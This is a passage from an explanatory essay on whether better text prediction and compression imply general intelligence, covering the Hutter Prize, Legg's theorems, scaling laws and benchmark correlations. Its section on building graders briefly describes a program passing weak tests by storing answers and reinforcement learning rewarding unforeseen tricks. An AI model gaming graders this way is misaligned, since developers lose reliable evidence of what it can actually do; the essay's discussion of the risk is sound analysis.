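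The weights in the formula are open to dispute. An agent that mastered one environment with a 3-bit program and failed everywhere else would score 0.125, while one that mastered a hundred environments with 10-bit programs would score only about 0.098. Legg and Hutter justified favouring simple environments by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their focus on decisions in many environments but rejects this justification. The definition is also hard to use as a test because, as Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledged in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, a calculation can approach the score but never finish.

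A perfect text predictor lacks the part of AIXI that compares plans. If asked to continue the record of a beginners' chess game, it would predict blunders, because beginners make them. To win, a machine must predict the results of different moves and choose between them. With ten options at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ possible plans, so the search would be very large even if perfect predictions took no computation. Someone also has to supply the goal. According to the course notes, AIXI would pursue any objective, however silly, with the same skill.

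Text can also mislead a planner, because it records the consequences of choices people made for their own reasons. People who call an ambulance are more likely to die that day than people who don't. A good predictor of medical records would reflect this, but a planner that mistook the correlation for causation would never call an ambulance. AIXI is less prone to this mistake because it learns from the results of its own actions, which a program that has only predicted text doesn't have.

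### A prize for compression

Hutter started his prize in 2006 to encourage the prediction half of this programme. According to the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, contestants compress a one-gigabyte extract of Wikipedia, and a 1% improvement on the record earns 1% of the nominal fund. The decompression program counts towards the total size, because otherwise a contestant could hide the whole file inside it. Hutter argues that an encyclopedia is a good snapshot of human knowledge, so the best possible compressor of it should understand that knowledge.

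The record listed in April 2026 was 110,793,128 bytes, or about 0.89 bits per character. Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll set it in September 2024, and it is 5% below the 2019 baseline. Other contestants have since built on their program, for example in *cmix-obias*.

Perfectly compressing one file wouldn't require an intelligent program. Hutter describes a thought experiment in which a program of a few kilobytes simulates the universe from its initial conditions, finds the Wikipedia extract and prints it. Nobody could use this program to predict anything else, and any intelligence would have gone into finding the program. The claim that perfect prediction requires general intelligence therefore has to be about text that the predictor has not seen.

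The Hutter Prize doesn't test this, since its rules allow programs that work on the contest file and fail on every other input. Hutter defends the rules by arguing that a program that learns its rules from the text will beat one full of handwritten rules, and should compress other texts well too. Fraser (2026), in *The Hutter Prize*, suspected that recent entries included systems heavily fitted to this one file, and asked whether a system with a better score was more intelligent.

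*Towards a Better Hutter Prize* praises the theory behind the contest but finds almost no visible influence on mainstream AI after 20 years. The rule that prevents cheating also excludes large models. A model one terabyte larger that saves 0.01 bits per byte would have to compress about 800 terabytes of text to make up for its size. Because nobody can memorise text that doesn't exist yet, the essay proposes a contest to predict future edits to Wikipedia instead.

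A large neural network can still compress text efficiently if its trained settings don't have to be stored. The compressor and decompressor start with identical untrained networks. The decompressor restores the first passage, trains its network on it, and uses the improved network to restore the next. The compressed file needs only the training program and the bits for each passage. The better the network predicts a passage before training on it, the fewer bits that passage needs. Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* uses the same file as the prize but has no hardware limits. In March 2026, a network of the type used in language models led the benchmark at 107,261,318 bytes.

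Jack Rae, then at OpenAI, extended the argument to large language models in a 2023 talk called "Compression for AGI" (artificial general intelligence). His abstract (in Fu 2023, *MLSys Seminar Episodes 76 + 77*) describes these models as state-of-the-art lossless compressors. Rae argued that they were beginning to confirm a hypothesis more than 70 years old, that models learn more fundamental and general capabilities from their data when they compress it better. This is the claim about increments, which only measurements of real models can test.

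### Understanding that nobody can use

A perfect predictor might work out the answers to many problems without giving people a way to use that ability. The physicist Michael Nielsen raised this objection in *What if we had oracles for common machine learning problems?*, a set of rough notes on Cognitive Medium. The notes discuss AI-complete problems, whose solution would also give researchers a generally intelligent machine. Turing's imitation game is the classic candidate. Translation is another, because an excellent translator of novels may have to follow allusions, wordplay and the author's ideas about what readers will think.

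Nielsen imagines a machine that translates difficult mathematics books perfectly. Even if it understands the mathematics deeply, its users can't ask it questions, and it can't prove a theorem or propose a new one. Further training might make that understanding available for other tasks, but researchers would have to show this in each case. He had seen a milder version of the problem in programs that outline objects in a picture. When people ran them on video, the outlines could jump in and out between frames. He concluded that because "interface matters", no narrowly scoped problem can be AI-complete.

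Text prediction has a much better interface than translation. A user can put a question in the prompt, and the most likely continuation is often an answer. Mahoney anticipated this in 1999, observing that answering "What are roses?" seems to take the same knowledge as completing "Roses are". People can put almost any intellectual task into words, so a model that can continue any text is not narrowly scoped in Nielsen's sense. Prompting therefore answers the translator example well, because users could ask a text predictor about the mathematics.

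It only partly answers the general objection, because the most likely continuation isn't always the best one. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 documents claiming to prove a famous conjecture contain a mistake. If a prompt opens with such a claim, a perfect predictor will nearly always continue it with a flawed proof. It may also be able to find the flaw, since it has to predict what mathematicians write when they review such proofs, but the user must find a prompt that brings this ability out. Developers make this easier by training models further after they have learned to predict text. The need for this extra training supports Nielsen's view that it may take more work to make a system's understanding usable.

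Nielsen also expected that learning to translate would help very little with robotics or machine vision. Hutter thinks text contains more information about the physical world than people suppose, because it relates words for objects to words for shapes and places. He cites the deaf and blind writer Helen Keller as evidence, but Keller had a body and a sense of touch, so her case is weak evidence for what can be learned from text alone. Hutter's conclusion is also limited to knowledge that someone could demonstrate in a written conversation, so it doesn't cover physical skills such as catching a ball, which a machine might describe perfectly but be unable to do.

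### Short of perfection

As the textbook example showed, a lower loss needn't bring any new ability to solve problems, even very close to the limit. If a predictor's average loss is *ε* bits per letter above the limit, its total excess over *N* letters is *Nε* bits, and it could lack any ability that would save no more than this. Solving the murder saved about 1 bit compared with knowing the habits of the genre. If the novel is 500,000 letters long, a predictor could be within two millionths of a bit per letter of the limit and still be unable to solve the murder.

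Nobody can measure how far a real predictor is from the limit, because the limit is unknown. Hutter notes that even if someone found the shortest possible program for the contest file, they would have no way to know it was the shortest.

Hutter suggests that most people would accept a machine as generally intelligent if it exceeded human performance in human environments. Human performance is a more practical standard than perfect prediction, but exceeding it at text prediction alone may not require general intelligence. Shannon's range of 0.6 to 1.3 bits per letter corresponds to a compressed file of 75 to 162.5 megabytes. In March 2026, 31 programs in Mahoney's table were below the upper figure, and it would be absurd to call them all generally intelligent, though none was below the lower figure. The comparison is loose because about a quarter of the uncompressed file consists of tables,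 links and other markup, while Shannon's subject guessed plain prose without capitals or punctuation.

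## Where does the difficulty go when the objective is simple?

The objective "predict the next symbol" fits in one line, so the difficulty must lie elsewhere, such as in the learner, the data or the computing power used in training. Tyler's critics suspected that the compression programme had only moved the difficulty to where it was harder to see, and the mathematics of prediction gives them some support.

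In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) asked how simple a program could be if it had to learn many patterns. His predictors see a sequence of 0s and 1s one bit at a time and guess the next bit. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, however long that takes. Solomonoff's mixture of all programs can learn every sequence that a program can generate, but no computer can run it. Legg wanted to know whether a predictor that computers could run might be as elegant and nearly as general.

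### A sequence that defeats the predictor

Every such predictor fails completely on some sequence, which we can construct by making each bit the opposite of the predictor's next guess. For a predictor that guesses 0 first and then always repeats the last bit, the first bit is 1. The predictor then guesses 1, so the second bit is 0, and then it guesses 0, so the third is 1. The sequence is 101010..., and the predictor gets every bit wrong, although the pattern is easy to see.

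A designer might try to repair it by having it guess the opposite of the last bit. The new predictor learns 101010... after one mistake, but the recipe now produces 1111.... The designer could also combine the two rules, so that the predictor counts the mistakes each rule would have made and follows the better one, repeating the last bit if they are level. This predictor learns both sequences, but the recipe defeats it with a slightly longer pattern:

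1 00 11 00 11 00 ...

A program can generate the defeating sequence by running a copy of the predictor and flipping each guess. If the predictor is 500 bits long and the instructions for flipping take 50 bits, the whole program is 550 bits long. So every predictor fails on some sequence that is about as simple as the predictor itself, where simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest program.

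Legg's main theorem follows from this. Suppose a predictor learns every sequence that a program of up to 1,000 bits can generate. The sequence that defeats it must then need a program longer than 1,000 bits. But the predictor plus 50 bits is enough to generate that sequence, so the predictor must be longer than 950 bits. In general, a predictor that can learn all sequences up to complexity *n* must have a complexity of about *n* or more. Random guessing doesn't avoid this limit, because the recipe can always choose the bit to which the predictor assigns the lower probability.

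Legg also described a predictor only slightly longer than *n* bits that learns all these sequences, so the bound is nearly exact. It runs every program of up to *n* bits side by side and copies one whose output matches the data so far. Some programs stop producing output, and no general test can identify them in advance. The predictor therefore has to contain the number of programs that never stop producing output, so that it can wait for the right number of them. This number takes up to about *n* bits to write down and accounts for nearly all of the predictor's length.

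It is also impossible to prove that a predictor is this general, even when it is. A short program could search through all possible proofs until it found one showing that some predictor can learn everything up to complexity 1,000,000. The program would need to store only the rules of proof and the number 1,000,000, which takes about 20 bits. If the search succeeded, the program would be a short description of that predictor, which contradicts Legg's theorem that such a predictor has no short description. So the proof can't exist. Legg put the threshold for this limit at a complexity in the order of 1,000, and concluded that research on very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

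### What the theorem leaves open

Legg's theorem concerns the worst case. A predictor that always guesses 0 will learn any sequence that ends in endless 0s, even if a million random bits come first, so a very simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences. Real text also need not contain the sequence that defeats a given predictor, because people don't write by running a language model and choosing the word it assigns the lowest probability.

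The theorem also measures only the program's length and allows it unlimited data, time and memory. Another of Legg's results shows how much this allowance matters. He described a short predictor that, after seeing *n* bits, runs every program of up to *n* bits for 2^(*n*+1) steps each, finds those whose output matches the data, and copies the next bit from the first of them. It can learn any sequence for which some program produces the *n*th bit in fewer than 2^*n* steps once *n* is large enough. Every sequence that anyone could compute in practice meets this condition.

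A general predictor of everything computable in practice can therefore be a short program, but the difficulty moves to its running time, which would make the program useless. It would take up to about 4 million steps to make a guess after 10 bits of data, and up to about 6 × 10⁶⁰ after 100 bits.

Legg pointed out that the same argument works if complexity includes running time. If a predictor takes a second per guess, the recipe can generate a sequence that defeats it, taking only slightly more than a second per bit. So no fast predictor can learn every sequence that slightly slower programs generate. This version is closer to the problem engineers face, but it is still about the worst case, and engineers can't use it to work out how long or how slow a good predictor of English must be.

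### No free lunch

Another well-known result, the no-free-lunch theorem, concerns the average case. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives a version for classification, the task of assigning labels to things. If every possible way of assigning the labels is equally likely, all learning algorithms have the same expected error on cases they haven't seen, which is 50% when there are two labels. People often cite the theorem to argue that no general-purpose learner can exist and that engineers must design a separate learner for each domain.

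For example, suppose an observer records the colour of the sky for four days, and it can only be blue or green. After three blue days, the full record must be either four blues or three blues followed by a green. If all records were equally likely at the start, these two are still equally likely, so the observer has learned nothing about the fourth day from the first three.

Lattimore and Hutter reject the assumption that all records are equally likely, because it would make tomorrow's sky as likely to be green as blue even after a thousand years of blue skies. They propose giving simpler possibilities more weight, as Solomonoff did and Occam's razor recommends. If "always blue" takes a 3-bit program and "three blues, then green" takes 6 bits, their weights are 1/8 and 1/64, and blue has a probability of 8/9 on the fourth day.

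This is a good answer to the claim that no general-purpose learner can exist, but it doesn't provide such a learner. Lattimore and Hutter proved that with these weights some algorithm does better than chance when it has seen all but a fixed number of the labels. They called this result "extremely weak" and thought that even the best algorithm would probably perform badly without good training data. Also, no program can compute the weights exactly.

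So every learner needs some assumption about which patterns are likely, and one very general assumption might be enough in principle. Neither the theorem nor the reply settles how much a practical learner must know about its domain in advance. Evidence on that question has to come from systems that people have built.

### Where the difficulty lies in practice

Solomonoff induction needs no knowledge of any particular subject, but its search through programs would never end. Language models avoid this search by adjusting one large network to fit an enormous amount of text. People had already done much of the hard work in producing that text, because someone had to prove a theorem or test a drug before anyone could write down the result.

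In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Benson-Tilsen argued that a language model's concepts are mostly "in the data". He thought that models need far more examples than people do to gain new concepts, and that they don't rework old concepts to fit new situations as people do. He admitted that "in the data" was vague. An answer might be in the data because someone wrote it down, or because the data contains enough information to work it out, and working out such answers is a large part of what people mean by intelligence.

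Some of the difficulty also goes into computing power. Hackett's *The biggest mistake in AI research* gives the example of o3, an OpenAI model that scored 87.5% in December 2024 on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. Running it on 100 puzzles cost $456,000. Hackett thinks that AI companies are "literally paying to avoid having new ideas". He follows the AI researcher François Chollet, who created the puzzles and defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, so if two systems are equally skilled, the one that uses fewer resources is more intelligent. By that standard, o3's cost counts heavily against it. If general intelligence instead means breadth of ability, an expensive system can still have it, and the cost shows only that the ability was expensive in 2024.

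AlphaZero relied on an exact simulator, which few problems outside games provide. It could use the rules of chess, shogi and Go to work out the position after any move and to tell for certain who had won a finished game. It could therefore try out moves in its search and play millions of practice games without risk. Nobody has an exact simulator for a business negotiation or a new drug. MuZero removed part of this requirement by learning a model, but it still needed the real game to practise on.

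Hackett argues that developers' choices are another hidden source of help. A chess program usually receives the board as numbers, so it doesn't need to see one. He describes a computer playing chess as "a human playing chess, albeit at a distance in time and space". That description fits Deep Blue, whose makers put expert knowledge into its scoring of positions. It fits AlphaZero less well, because AlphaZero found strong moves that its makers could not have found for it, though they did choose the board's format and design the learning method.

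### When the objective is reward

An even more general objective is to collect as much reward as possible. In their 2021 paper "Reward is enough", David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that this objective could account for intelligence and all its associated abilities. A fox that has to find food all winter, for example, does better if it can see, remember, plan and anticipate what rabbits will do. Under this proposal, the difficulty lies partly in the environment, which must be rich enough to make such abilities useful, and partly in the agent, which must be able to learn them.

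In an interview in AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), Stephen Hanson asked Sutton whether the paper should have explained how an agent builds a model of the world. Sutton replied that the paper was only about the problem: "Reward is enough for the problem, in my eyes, not for the solution." He thought reward specified the problem well enough to drive an agent to create the model. He also defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, and said that anything with a general ability to maximise reward was therefore intelligent "almost by definition". That definition makes the proposal hard to deny, but engineers can learn very little from it about how difficult such an agent would be to build.

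Even the one-line objective may hide some difficulty, because someone has to choose the rewards. Bowling (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, examined Sutton's older idea that people can describe any goal or purpose as maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward. Bowling set out the conditions a goal must meet for the idea to hold, without confirming or refuting it outright. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) disputes the newer proposal's reliance on a single number. Silver and his co-authors had defended that reliance by arguing that one number can represent a weighted combination of several aims.

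*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) contains a proof that some tasks have no suitable reward if the reward can depend only on the current situation and action. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a robot visits two rooms in turn and sets the lamp in each to red or blue. Its owner wants the lamps to match but doesn't mind which colour they are. There are four possible rewards, one for each colour in each room:

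| | Room 1 | Room 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Red | *a* | *b* |
| Blue | *c* | *d* |

The two matching arrangements earn *a* + *b* and *c* + *d*, and the two mismatched ones earn *a* + *d* and *c* + *b*. The rewards in each pair add up to *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*, so the matching arrangements can't both earn more than the mismatched ones. The designer could solve this problem by letting the reward depend on what the robot did in the previous room, but would first have to notice the problem. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* also gives efficient algorithms that check whether a suitable reward exists and construct one if it does. These algorithms require an exact statement of the task, which is often the hardest part to supply.

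### Building the grader

To train language models by reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, developers have to supply problems and a way to grade the answers. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), observes that many answers are easier to check than to find. A sudoku may take an hour to solve and a minute to check. Other answers are harder to check than to find. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in seconds, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years.

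Wei's rule is that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five conditions that make a task verifiable. People must agree on what a good solution is, and a grader must be able to check any solution within seconds and check many at the same time. Grades must closely track the real quality of solutions, and they should rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them. Wei expects that within a few years AI will solve any solvable problem that meets all five.

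He supports the rule by pointing out that AI has so far solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed, and that nearly all the popular ones met the first four conditions. But he also says that a benchmark that failed these conditions would struggle to become popular, so the record contains very few hard-to-grade tasks for comparison. The record shows that AI has done well on gradable tasks, but it doesn't show that progress is proportional to gradability. Nobody has a scale for gradability either, so "proportional" is best read loosely.

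Solutions can also be easy to check but hard to find. Factoring a large number is hard, for example, even though a computer can check proposed factors almost instantly by multiplying them. A wrong guess usually earns no partial credit that would show the learner how to improve, so factoring fails Wei's fifth condition. His shorter statement, that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify, omits that condition and is too strong.

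Wei notes that people can often make a task easier to check by doing some work in advance, such as writing an answer key for a mathematics problem or a set of tests for a program. This moves human effort from solving the problem to preparing the grader, which can then check millions of attempts. But a poor grader can accept bad solutions. If a developer tests a sorting program on only ten lists, a program that has stored the sorted versions will pass. Reinforcement learning makes this risk worse because it strengthens whatever earns the reward, including tricks the developer did not foresee. A thorough grader must allow for every input the program might receive, and writing one can be harder than writing a program that works.

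### Building the network by hand

CompressARC, a small system for solving ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, needs very little data but a lot of human design. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow a hidden rule, and the solver must apply the rule to a new grid. One puzzle requires shrinking a large object and giving it the colour of some scattered dots. In *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, Liao and Gu (2025) trained CompressARC separately on each puzzle, without its solution or any other data.

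The method is based on compression. Many programs could print a complete puzzle, with any grid in place of the missing answer. By Occam's razor, the shortest of these programs will probably fill in the right answer, because reusing the hidden rule saves space. Searching all these programs would take far too long, so Liao and Gu instead used a neural network that turns random numbers into grids, and adjusted it to reproduce the known grids using as little extra information as possible. The network fills in the missing grid in the process.

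CompressARC solved 20% of the public evaluation puzzles and 34.75% of the training puzzles, with up to two guesses and about 20 minutes of training per puzzle. A more standard network trained only on the example grids in each puzzle solved 0.75% of the evaluation puzzles. This is strong evidence that CompressARC's design or objective made a great difference, but it doesn't show how much each contributed.

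CompressARC's design contained a lot of knowledge about the puzzles. Liao and Gu made the network treat colours as interchangeable and rotated or mirrored puzzles as equivalent, and gave it operations suited to grids, such as shifting by one pixel. They used the training puzzles to improve this design, so people learned from examples that the network never saw. CompressARC's failures also reflect its design. The operations in its layers let it extend a pattern over a short distance but not a long one.

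Liao and Gu present their result as a challenge to the assumption that intelligence requires training on massive amounts of data. The result shows that a system can solve some of these puzzles without such training. But success with an architecture designed for coloured grids gives little reason to expect success with text or medicine, where somebody would have to find the right design again.

### Is the difficulty conserved?

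No theorem shows that a simple objective can only move difficulty around without reducing it. Legg's bound comes closest, but it applies to only one kind of difficulty, program length, and his short predictor avoids it for every sequence that anyone could compute in practice. That predictor takes absurdly long to run, so difficulty of one kind can turn into a vastly larger amount of another. It can also turn into a smaller amount, as it did when CompressARC used 20 minutes of training in place of a search that nobody could finish, and still solved a fifth of the evaluation puzzles.

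Before electronic calculators, people multiplied long numbers with tables of logarithms. They looked up the logarithms of the two numbers, added them, and looked up the number whose logarithm was the sum. The method replaced multiplication with addition by moving the difficulty into the tables. Mathematicians spent years calculating the tables, but they did this once, and thousands of people then saved time for centuries.

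A useful way to judge a substitution is therefore to ask whether people must do the hard work again for each new task.

| Case | Where much of the difficulty lies | Does it return with each new task? |
|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff induction | An endless search through programs | Yes |
| Language models | Human writing and computing power | Often not, since one trained model can do many tasks |
| AlphaZero | An exact simulator and a great deal of practice | Yes, for each new game |
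| "Reward is enough" | The environment and the agent's learning | Nobody knows, because the proposal leaves the agent's design open |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | Problems and graders | It depends on how far the skills transfer to other tasks |
| CompressARC | A network designed by hand | The design works for other puzzles of this type, but the training starts again |

Language models are extremely expensive to train, but unlike AlphaZero, the same trained model can be used to translate a letter, explain a law or write a program. A gain in language modelling is therefore better evidence of generality than a gain at chess, even if much of the difficulty lies in text that people had already written.

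### The bitter lesson

Moving the difficulty also helps if it moves to a resource that keeps getting cheaper, such as computing power. Sutton (2019) argued in *The Bitter Lesson* that the same pattern had recurred over 70 years of AI research. Researchers built their own knowledge of a task into their programs, which helped at first and was satisfying. Their progress then levelled off, and a more general method overtook them by using much more computing power, which had become cheaper. Sutton thought search and learning were the two methods that could keep improving as computing power grew.

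His examples included chess and Go. He also described a 1970s competition in which speech-recognition programs based on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did much more calculation. In computer vision, researchers once wrote programs to look for edges and simple shapes, but neural networks that learned from data later performed much better.

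McCarthy regretted the loss of human-like techniques from chess programming, but Sutton thought the researchers who favoured these techniques were "not good losers". AlphaZero partly supports both views, because it used one of these techniques but acquired it in the way Sutton would have recommended.

Sutton's examples all had clear scores, and the learning methods had plenty of data or a simulator to practise with. These examples give good reason to expect general methods to win on similar tasks, but less reason where data is scarce or no one can grade the results. CompressARC had almost no data, and its hand-built assumptions helped it a good deal. Even the vision networks Sutton praised kept some assumptions about images, including convolution, which applies the same calculation to every part of a picture.

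"You still have to come up with the general methods," Benson-Tilsen wrote in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, replying to people who take the bitter lesson to mean that computing power matters and clever algorithms don't. Finding a way to apply a large amount of computing power to a task is still a problem, though a different one from programming a solution by hand. Sutton's essay is consistent with this reply, since he wanted researchers to build in methods that could discover things for themselves and didn't claim that such methods would appear without research.

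They could still disagree about how many general methods are missing. If present forms of search and learning are enough, most of the remaining progress could come from more computing power. Benson-Tilsen thought, without much confidence, that researchers still lacked some of the necessary ideas. One proposal for doing without those ideas is to simulate evolution on a huge scale, since real evolution produced human intelligence without anyone understanding how. Benson-Tilsen broadly agreed that this would work with enough computing power, but he expected early attempts to produce almost nothing interesting. More accurate physics or a search for more promising simulated worlds might help, but would need even more computing power. Shortcuts that reduce the computation might remove something that evolution had needed.

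## Does a lower prediction loss bring broader ability?

More computing power reliably lowers a language model's prediction loss. If every reduction also brought some general intelligence, as the claim about increments holds, researchers could make much progress toward general intelligence without the new ideas that Benson-Tilsen thought were missing. They have tested this claim by comparing many models' losses with their scores on other tasks.

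### How loss falls with size and data

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a formula for the loss of a language model, often called the Chinchilla law after a model they trained:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*a* + *B*/*D*^*b*

*L* is the average loss on text the model hasn't seen. *E* is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model with unlimited training text, so it estimates the text's entropy. *A*/*N*^*a* is the added loss from having only *N* parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. *B*/*D*^*b* is the added loss from training on only *D* tokens. Researchers find the constants by training many models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitting the formula to their losses.

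Suppose *E* is 2 bits per token, each penalty is 0.4 bits, and *a* and *b* are both 1/3. The loss is then 2.8 bits. Increasing the number of parameters eightfold halves the penalty for model size, which lowers the loss by 0.2 bits. The next eightfold increase lowers it by only 0.1. If the amount of text stays the same, the loss can never fall below 2.4 bits, however large the model becomes. Training compute is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*, so increasing both eightfold takes about 64 times as much. That lowers the loss from 2.8 to 2.4 bits, and another 64-fold increase in compute lowers it to 2.2.

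The formula predicts the average loss over all tokens, but not which tokens a better model will improve on.

### What an average can hide

As in the textbook example, a large gain in reasoning may hardly lower the average loss. Suppose one token in 1,000 needs real reasoning, and a model raises its probability for these tokens from 0.1 to 0.9. Its loss on each of them falls by log₂(9), or about 3.17 bits, but its average loss falls by only about 0.003 bits per token. If the model instead raises its probability for every second token by 5%, for example from 0.40 to 0.42, its loss on each of those falls by 0.07 bits and its average loss falls by about 0.035 bits per token, eleven times as much.

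These models are extreme cases. In practice, the same training might improve both kinds of prediction. The average loss would then be a good guide to reasoning, even though reasoning contributes almost nothing to it. Only measurements can show whether loss on the hard tokens falls along with the average.

### Compression and test scores

The best-known measurements support a close link between lower prediction loss and broader ability. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared 31 public language models, using average scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and common sense, programming, and mathematics as a stand-in for intelligence. It also measured how many bits per character each model needed to compress recent web pages, program code and mathematics papers. The researchers chose recent text because the models were unlikely to have trained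 on it.

Models that compressed better scored higher, and the relation was almost a straight line. The correlation between bits per character and average score was −0.93, where −1 would put every model exactly on a falling line. Scores were typically about 3 percentage points off the line, little more than rewording a benchmark's questions can shift them. Within each of the three areas, the correlation was about −0.95. The models came from different organisations and differed in size, design and training data, so the link is not limited to one way of building them.

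Huang and colleagues' choice of models helped produce a close linear fit. They included only well-trained models, because weak ones give noisy scores. They also left three models from Alibaba's Qwen series out of the mathematics comparison, after finding signs that the models had trained on benchmark questions. Leaving them out was reasonable, but their case illustrates how such training can raise a benchmark score without a matching improvement in compression. The correlation also doesn't establish that better prediction caused the higher scores, since developers with more computing power and better data may have improved both.

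The strength of the correlation depended a good deal on the type of text. It was much weaker when Huang and colleagues compared mathematics scores with the compression of ordinary web pages, or common-sense scores with the compression of code. On a test in which models solved mathematics problems by writing short programs, scores correlated more strongly with the compression of a mixture of code and mathematics papers than with the compression of either alone. The choice of text should have mattered less if loss measured one general ability, so loss on a body of text seems to measure mainly the abilities that this text calls for.

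The straight line has not held up well for programming. In *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) initially found no clear relation when they applied the earlier method to several newer code models. They thought this was partly because the tests covered only the completion of Python programs and models often answered in a form that the grader couldn't use. StarCoder2-3B gave 136 empty answers on a single benchmark, but only one after brief extra training on the answer format. Its earlier score had understated what it could do, a small example of Nielsen's point that understanding may need further work before anyone can use it.

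With this extra training and a wider set of tests, the link returned, but it followed a curve. The correlation between bits per character and the logarithm of the score was −0.956, so each equal saving in bits multiplied the score by about the same factor. If one saving raised a score from 20 to 25, the next saving of the same size would raise it to about 31. The curve cannot continue indefinitely, because scores stop at 100. Xuyang and colleagues chose the logarithm after comparing how well different curves fitted, so the evidence that better compression goes with better programming is stronger than the evidence for this exact shape.

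### Abilities that appear late

Developers train public models in many different ways, so comparisons between the models mix together the effects of those differences. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) removed most of these differences by training more than 30 models of their own on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. The models had 300 million to 32 billion parameters, and the longest training runs covered 3 trillion tokens.

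Models with the same loss got nearly the same scores on 12 tests, whatever their size. A small model trained for a long time did about as well as a large one trained briefly to the same loss. On eight of the tests, which included reading comprehension and general-knowledge questions, scores improved steadily as the loss fell.

The other four tests used exam questions and mathematics word problems, in English and Chinese. Models did no better than guessing on these until their loss fell to about 3.2 bits per token (2.2 in the natural-logarithm units that researchers usually use), after which their scores began to rise. So for much of the training, better prediction brought no measurable gain on these harder tests, as the averaging example would suggest.

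The same result is some of the best evidence that a lower loss brings broader ability. Models with losses above the threshold could beat chance on eight of the 12 tests, while models well below it could do so on all of them. The breadth is limited, since every test was a set of written questions with fixed answers, but nobody had trained the models separately for each test.

A threshold in loss can look like a sudden jump in ability when researchers compare models by size. In the made-up law above, suppose a model has a loss of 2.4 bits and enough training text to make the data penalty negligible. If an ability appears only at 2.1 bits, the size penalty must fall from 0.4 to 0.1, which takes 64 times as many parameters. All the models in between would lack the ability, even though their losses fell smoothly.

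In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues drew attention to such jumps. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger models had it, so nobody could predict it just by extending the trend in the smaller models' performance. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the jumps came from how researchers scored the tests.

Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns a point only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right with probability 0.6 will get the whole answer right about 0.6% of the time. At 0.8 per token, it succeeds 11% of the time, and at 0.95, 60%. As per-token accuracy rises steadily, the test score stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. A score that gave credit for each correct token would show the improvement throughout.

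To check whether this explained their own thresholds, Du and colleagues rescored two of the four tests. They first used the probability the model gave to the correct option, which can rise gradually even while the model still chooses wrongly. This probability stayed at chance until the loss reached the same threshold.

They then used the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities for all the options, so lower is better. This score did improve before the threshold, but it didn't get below 0.75, which is what a model gets by giving each of four options a probability of 25%. A model that chose at random with complete confidence would average 1.5, so it could halve its score by becoming less confident, without learning any of the answers.

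The choice of score therefore explains some jumps but probably not all of them. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of attempts to predict large models from small ones, similarly reports that careful scoring reduces the irregularities without eliminating them. The two explanations have different consequences for the claim about increments. If a harsh score hid steady improvement, every fall in loss brought some ability that the test failed to detect. If even the probability of the right answer didn't change, those falls in loss brought nothing for that task, though they may have helped with others. Du and colleagues also warn that larger models are not guaranteed to cross any further thresholds.

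### When equal loss means unequal ability

The close match between loss and scores in these experiments depended on keeping the training method fixed. Liu, Xie and colleagues varied the method in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022). They generated artificial text from known rules, which let them calculate the lowest possible loss. They trained models to fill in missing words until several had almost reached that loss, and tested how well a simple classifier could use each model's internal values to identify hidden features of the sentences, such as their grammatical structure.

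Liu and colleagues compared two models of the same design, each with 235 million parameters. The models had nearly equal prediction losses, 3.204 and 3.206, but the first scored 49.2% on one test and the second scored 42.3%. The researchers had trained the second with an extra objective meant to lower its scores on such tests without making its predictions worse. They also tested a table of the exactly correct probabilities, which had the lowest possible loss, 3.196, but scored 39.7%, worse than either model.

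Even without sabotage, models with similar losses performed differently. Some models kept getting better at the tests after their loss had stopped falling, and larger models did better than smaller ones with almost the same loss. Liu and colleagues linked these differences to the flatness of a model's solution, meaning how little its loss rises when its parameters change slightly. Ordinary training tends to drift towards flatter solutions, and models with flatter solutions did better on the tests. So the training algorithm, which is part of the learner, contributed to performance in a way that the loss didn't measure.

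These results prove that loss alone doesn't determine ability, but they don't show how often models with the same loss differ in ability in practice. The text was artificial, the models filled in gaps instead of predicting what came next, and the effects were strongest near the lowest possible loss. Du and colleagues argue that large language models are still far from that minimum.

In language models trained on ordinary text, lower prediction loss does not always bring predictable gains on other tasks. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined results for 46 tasks from an earlier study. Performance followed a smooth, predictable trend on only 18 (39%). On the rest, scores rose suddenly, rose and then fell, got worse as the models improved at prediction, or showed too much noise or too little trend to extrapolate.

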